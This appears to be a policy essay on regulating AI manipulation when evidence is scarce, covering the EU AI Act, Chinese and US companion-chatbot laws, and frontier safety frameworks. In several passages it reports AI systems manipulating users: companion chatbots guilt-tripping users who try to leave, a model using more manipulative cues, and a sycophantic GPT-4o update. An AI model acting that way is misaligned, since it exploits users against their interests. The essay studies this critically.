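AI changes quickly, while evidence about its effects takes time to collect. A six-month trial of a companion chatbot may report its results after the developer has replaced the model. Bengio and colleagues call this problem the evidence dilemma and think it is most acute where scientific understanding is weakest. They leave governments to choose whether to risk acting too early or too late.

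The right choice depends partly on what a government proposes to do. Suppose a feared harm has a probability $p$ of being real and would cost society $L$. A restriction costs $C$ and would prevent a share $e$ of the harm. On average, the restriction is worthwhile if

$$p > \frac{C}{eL}$$

Suppose the harm would do 1,000 units of damage. Banning companion chatbots would prevent all of it but cause 400 units of other losses, mostly the company and comfort users get from them, so a ban would be justified only if the harm were more than 40% likely. Requiring the chatbots to let people leave without pleading with them to stay might prevent only a tenth of the damage, but if the rule caused just 2 units of other losses, a probability slightly above 2% would justify it. These numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to agree on.

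The formula also leaves out the option of acting later. A government that waits a year may learn whether the harm is real, but that is a good reason to wait only if any damage during the year would be small and reversible.

### Precaution and its critics

The best-known version of the precautionary principle comes from the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under this version, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. The principle is modest because it still requires a serious threat and a measure worth its cost.

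Stronger versions of the precautionary principle require developers to prove that a product is safe before they release it. No chatbot developer could do this for harms too rare to show up in a trial.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong precautionary principle contradicts itself, because precautions carry risks too. The principle would forbid requiring chatbots to end any conversation about suicide, but it would also forbid leaving out that requirement, because either choice could leave some users in more danger.

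In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) object to the demand that regulators have strong evidence before they act. They agree that evidence is irreplaceable, but argue that too high a standard leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They add that industries have used calls for "evidence-based policy" to delay regulation, as in the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985.

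A company that runs a companion chatbot has the conversations, the results of its own product tests and records of who cancelled. If regulators can't act without proof of injury, and can't see those records until they act, they may never get the proof. Casper and colleagues therefore argue that regulation should first aim to find out about risks. They set out 15 goals, including incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. They find that all seven jurisdictions they examined, including the EU, China and the United States, could do substantially more.

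The tobacco companies' history is a reason to question the motives of people who ask for more evidence about AI, but it doesn't show that all of them are stalling. The evidence linking smoking to lung cancer was already very strong by 1965. Nobody has comparable evidence that chatbots cause delusions, let alone that they weaken human judgment. The case for collecting evidence holds whether the harm turns out to be large or negligible.

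The source of the evidence also matters. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examines the public comments that American agencies receive on proposed AI rules. It describes the danger of "information capture", in which companies facing regulation gain control over decisions by submitting so much technically complex material. An agency with three staff to read 4,000 pages of comments, for example, may rely on whoever wrote the clearest summary.

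### What alarm can cost

Warnings about manipulation can also do harm. In two American experiments by Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), warning people about deepfakes didn't help them spot fake political videos, but made them more likely to disbelieve real ones. In experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, Hoes and colleagues (2024) found that common measures against misinformation, such as fact-checks and media literacy tips, made people more sceptical of both false and true claims.

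If most of what people read is true, a general loss of trust could leave them worse informed. Suppose someone sees 95 true claims and 5 false ones, and believes 80% of the true and 40% of the false. If a warning cuts both rates by 10 percentage points, she will believe, on average, 9.5 fewer true claims and 0.5 fewer false ones. Preventing one dangerous false belief could still matter more than losing several unimportant true ones.

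Acting on a suspicion can also do political damage. In December 2024 Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election, in which more than nine million people had voted. One reason was the opaque use of digital technology and AI in the campaign. Intelligence reports described a coordinated effort on TikTok, but nobody had measured how many votes it changed. The court also cited breaches of campaign finance rules, which a court can establish without knowing how many voters were persuaded.

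These drawbacks are a reason to make warnings specific. People can check a warning like "This caller may be using your grandson's voice, so ring him back", whereas "AI can manipulate anyone" only gives them a reason to doubt everything.

### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. To show a breach, a regulator must establish that the technique materially distorted people's behaviour, or was meant to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision and leading them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. The regulator must also show that this caused, or is reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm". A parallel ban covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic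 situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The words "reasonably likely" mean that a regulator can act before anyone is injured. It also doesn't have to prove that the company meant to distort anyone's behaviour, since the effect is enough. This avoids much of the philosophers' dispute about whether a chatbot can intend anything. The Act's preamble adds that harm may accumulate over time, which matters for a product that people use every night.

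The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 give examples of prohibited systems, such as a chatbot that imitates the voice of a friend or relative to carry out a scam, and a companion app whose emotional cues make users dependent on it and could contribute to suicidal behaviour. Ordinary persuasion remains legal if it is transparent and respects people's autonomy. The guidelines don't bind the courts, so how likely and significant a harm must be for a system to be prohibited will remain uncertain until judges decide some cases.

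The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models. Its safety chapter lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models should assess, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The chapter covers the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs among large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. Developers who follow the code should look for this risk before anyone has been harmed, but the code contains little about clingy chatbots that affect individual lonely users.

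### Rules on companion chatbots

China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since July 2026, regulate how the services are designed. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 required providers to watch for signs of dependence or distress and to intervene. If a user appeared to be at risk of self-harm, a human operator sometimes had to take over. The draft also barred companion services from obstructing users who wanted to leave, a clause that a regulator could enforce using only a record of the conversation.

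A provider has to analyse intimate conversations to look for distress, which means a good deal of surveillance. The same draft also banned content that the authorities considered harmful to national interests. A low standard of evidence is more dangerous when a government also uses it to control what people may say.

American states have mostly chosen disclosure and crisis planning. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companion chatbots to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a human, and requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. California's law, in force since January 2026, has similar requirements and adds that known minors must be reminded at least every three hours to take a break. From July 2027, California will also require operators to report each year how often they refer users to crisis services, the kind of evidence-gathering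 Casper and colleagues recommend.

Neither law requires the state to prove that chatbots cause suicide before these duties apply. But a Californian can sue under the state's law only if a violation caused them actual injury. An earlier version of the California bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from encouraging more use, but legislators removed that requirement.

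### Google DeepMind's capability level

AI companies also set thresholds for themselves. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models. Most of these commitments are voluntary.

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Under the current *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, enough that one could reasonably expect additional harm "at severe scale". The company calls the level exploratory and recommends only moderately strict security against theft of such a model, arguing that the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself.

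Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company applied the level. The company counted only outcome harms, although its own researchers regard a failed manipulation attempt as a wrong in itself. The researchers tested the model against printed cards with 610 people in Britain, much as Akbulut and colleagues did, and measured changes in opinion and willingness to sign a petition or donate. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was not significantly more effective. The company concluded that the model was not close to the "alert threshold" that would prompt a closer look.

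Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports the same result for the next model. The model's largest effect on beliefs was an odds ratio of 3.6 compared with material not involving AI. If 20% of people changed their minds after reading that material, an odds ratio of 3.6 would mean that about 47% did so after talking with the model. This large effect still fell below the alert threshold. Neither document gives the odds ratio needed to reach the threshold, so outsiders can't tell how close the model came.

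Signing a petition is also very different from suffering severe harm. The test is useful for showing that a new model is no more persuasive than the last one, but it doesn't measure the effects of talking to the model every day for a year, or of a fraudster using it on 10,000 pensioners.

If a model reached the alert threshold, Google DeepMind would assess how close it was to the critical level, with outside experts if needed, but wouldn't automatically hold the model back. It might raise the alert threshold if it judged the danger remote. Before publicly releasing a model that reached the critical level, the company would need a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk was acceptable. In deciding whether the risk is acceptable, it may consider whether other companies already offer similar models with weaker safeguards, so each company could justify its release by pointing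 to the others.

The April 2026 version added lower "tracked" levels for some other risks, to catch significant harm before it becomes severe, but none for manipulation. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the new levels but found that the framework still relies on the company's own judgment, with limited external accountability. Google DeepMind is nevertheless more specific about manipulation than most of its competitors. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also includes an assessment of harmful manipulation.

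### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four dangers, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. The highest risk level for persuasion was for a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed it. The company now tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

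- There is a plausible route to severe harm.
- Tests can measure the capability.
- The harm would be severe, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- The harm is "net new", so nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021.
- The harm is immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI's explanation is that persuasion doesn't fit the criteria, but it doesn't specify which ones. Persuasion seems to meet the second, since many experiments have measured it. It meets the third less easily, because the AI-linked fraud losses that the FBI counted for 2025 are less than half a percent of $200 billion. It may also fail the fourth, since propaganda and fraud existed before chatbots, and the fifth, since most effects of a conversation fade. A gradual loss of control over institutions might be both severe and impossible to remedy,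 but nobody has shown that persuasion would lead to it.

OpenAI also argued that many of the challenges need society-wide solutions, such as standards for labelling AI-generated content. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it said it would deal with persuasion through rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that society has to respond too but didn't think this excused the company from acting.

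He has a point, because OpenAI could have moved persuasion to its "research categories", a list of dangers that don't yet meet the criteria but deserve more study, as it did with nuclear and radiological risks. By leaving persuasion off both lists, OpenAI dropped a public commitment to keep developing tests for it under the framework, although the company said it would continue to study the subject.

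OpenAI has since addressed persuasion again in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with the EU code and a Californian law. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. It defines three tiers of danger for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, which OpenAI says may be better handled by monitoring after release than by tests beforehand. Monitoring does catch some things that tests can't, such as the Iranian fake-news operation. But OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o reached the public partly because the company had no specific test for sycophancy.

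OpenAI is much more cautious about hacking than about persuasion, for which it has set no capability levels. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it disclosed that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the critical level for hacking.

### Anthropic's rules of conduct

Anthropic has not made persuasion a threshold in the same way. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024, since replaced, acknowledged that highly persuasive models could pose risks but said the capability was too poorly understood to include in its commitments.

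Anthropic treats manipulation mainly as misconduct. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic tells the model not to exploit people's psychological weaknesses, and not to manipulate users against their own interests even when the business deploying it asks for this. The rule doesn't depend on how many people such manipulation would hurt. However, a model may break the rule despite being trained to follow it.

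### A chatbot that makes users feel guilty

Suppose a companion app answers 40% of goodbyes by saying it will be lonely. An audit has documented the messages, and an experiment shows that they keep people talking longer. Nobody has shown that any user has lost sleep, money or friends because of the messages.

| Rule or policy | Who would act | What they would need to show | Is this evidence enough? |
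|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | National regulators | Impaired decisions and a reasonable likelihood of significant harm | Probably not |
| EU code of practice | The model's developer, overseen by the Commission | A risk of manipulation on a large scale | No |
| China's draft rules | The provider and regulators | That the app obstructs users who want to leave | Possibly |
| California's companion law | An injured user | A violation and an injury from it | No |
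| New York's companion law | The state attorney general | A missing reminder or crisis protocol | No |
| Google DeepMind's capability level | The company | A capability likely to add harm at severe scale | No |
| OpenAI's tracked categories | The company | Nothing, because persuasion isn't a category | No |
| Anthropic's constitution | The company, if the app uses Claude | That the model manipulated users against their interests | Probably |

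A case under Article 5 of the EU AI Act would be weakest on harm, because an extra minute of conversation isn't significant. It would be stronger if the app were aimed at teenagers or if users came back night after night against their own wishes. Older EU consumer law may be easier to use. It prohibits unfair commercial practices that are likely to distort an average consumer's decisions about a transaction, and the Commission counts continuing to use an online service as such a decision. A consumer authority might therefore be able to act without finding an injured user.

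In China, much would depend on whether a plea counts as an obstruction when the user can still close the app. In California and New York, the company could issue every reminder on schedule and keep sending the guilt-inducing messages.

The app's maker could produce better evidence than anyone else. It could turn the messages off for a random half of its adult users for two months, then compare how late each group stayed up, how often its members tried to cut down and how many asked for help. If the messages made no difference to any of these, a regulator would have little reason to pursue the company under Article 5. If they did, and the company had to hand over the results, the regulator would have evidence that significant harm was reasonably likely.
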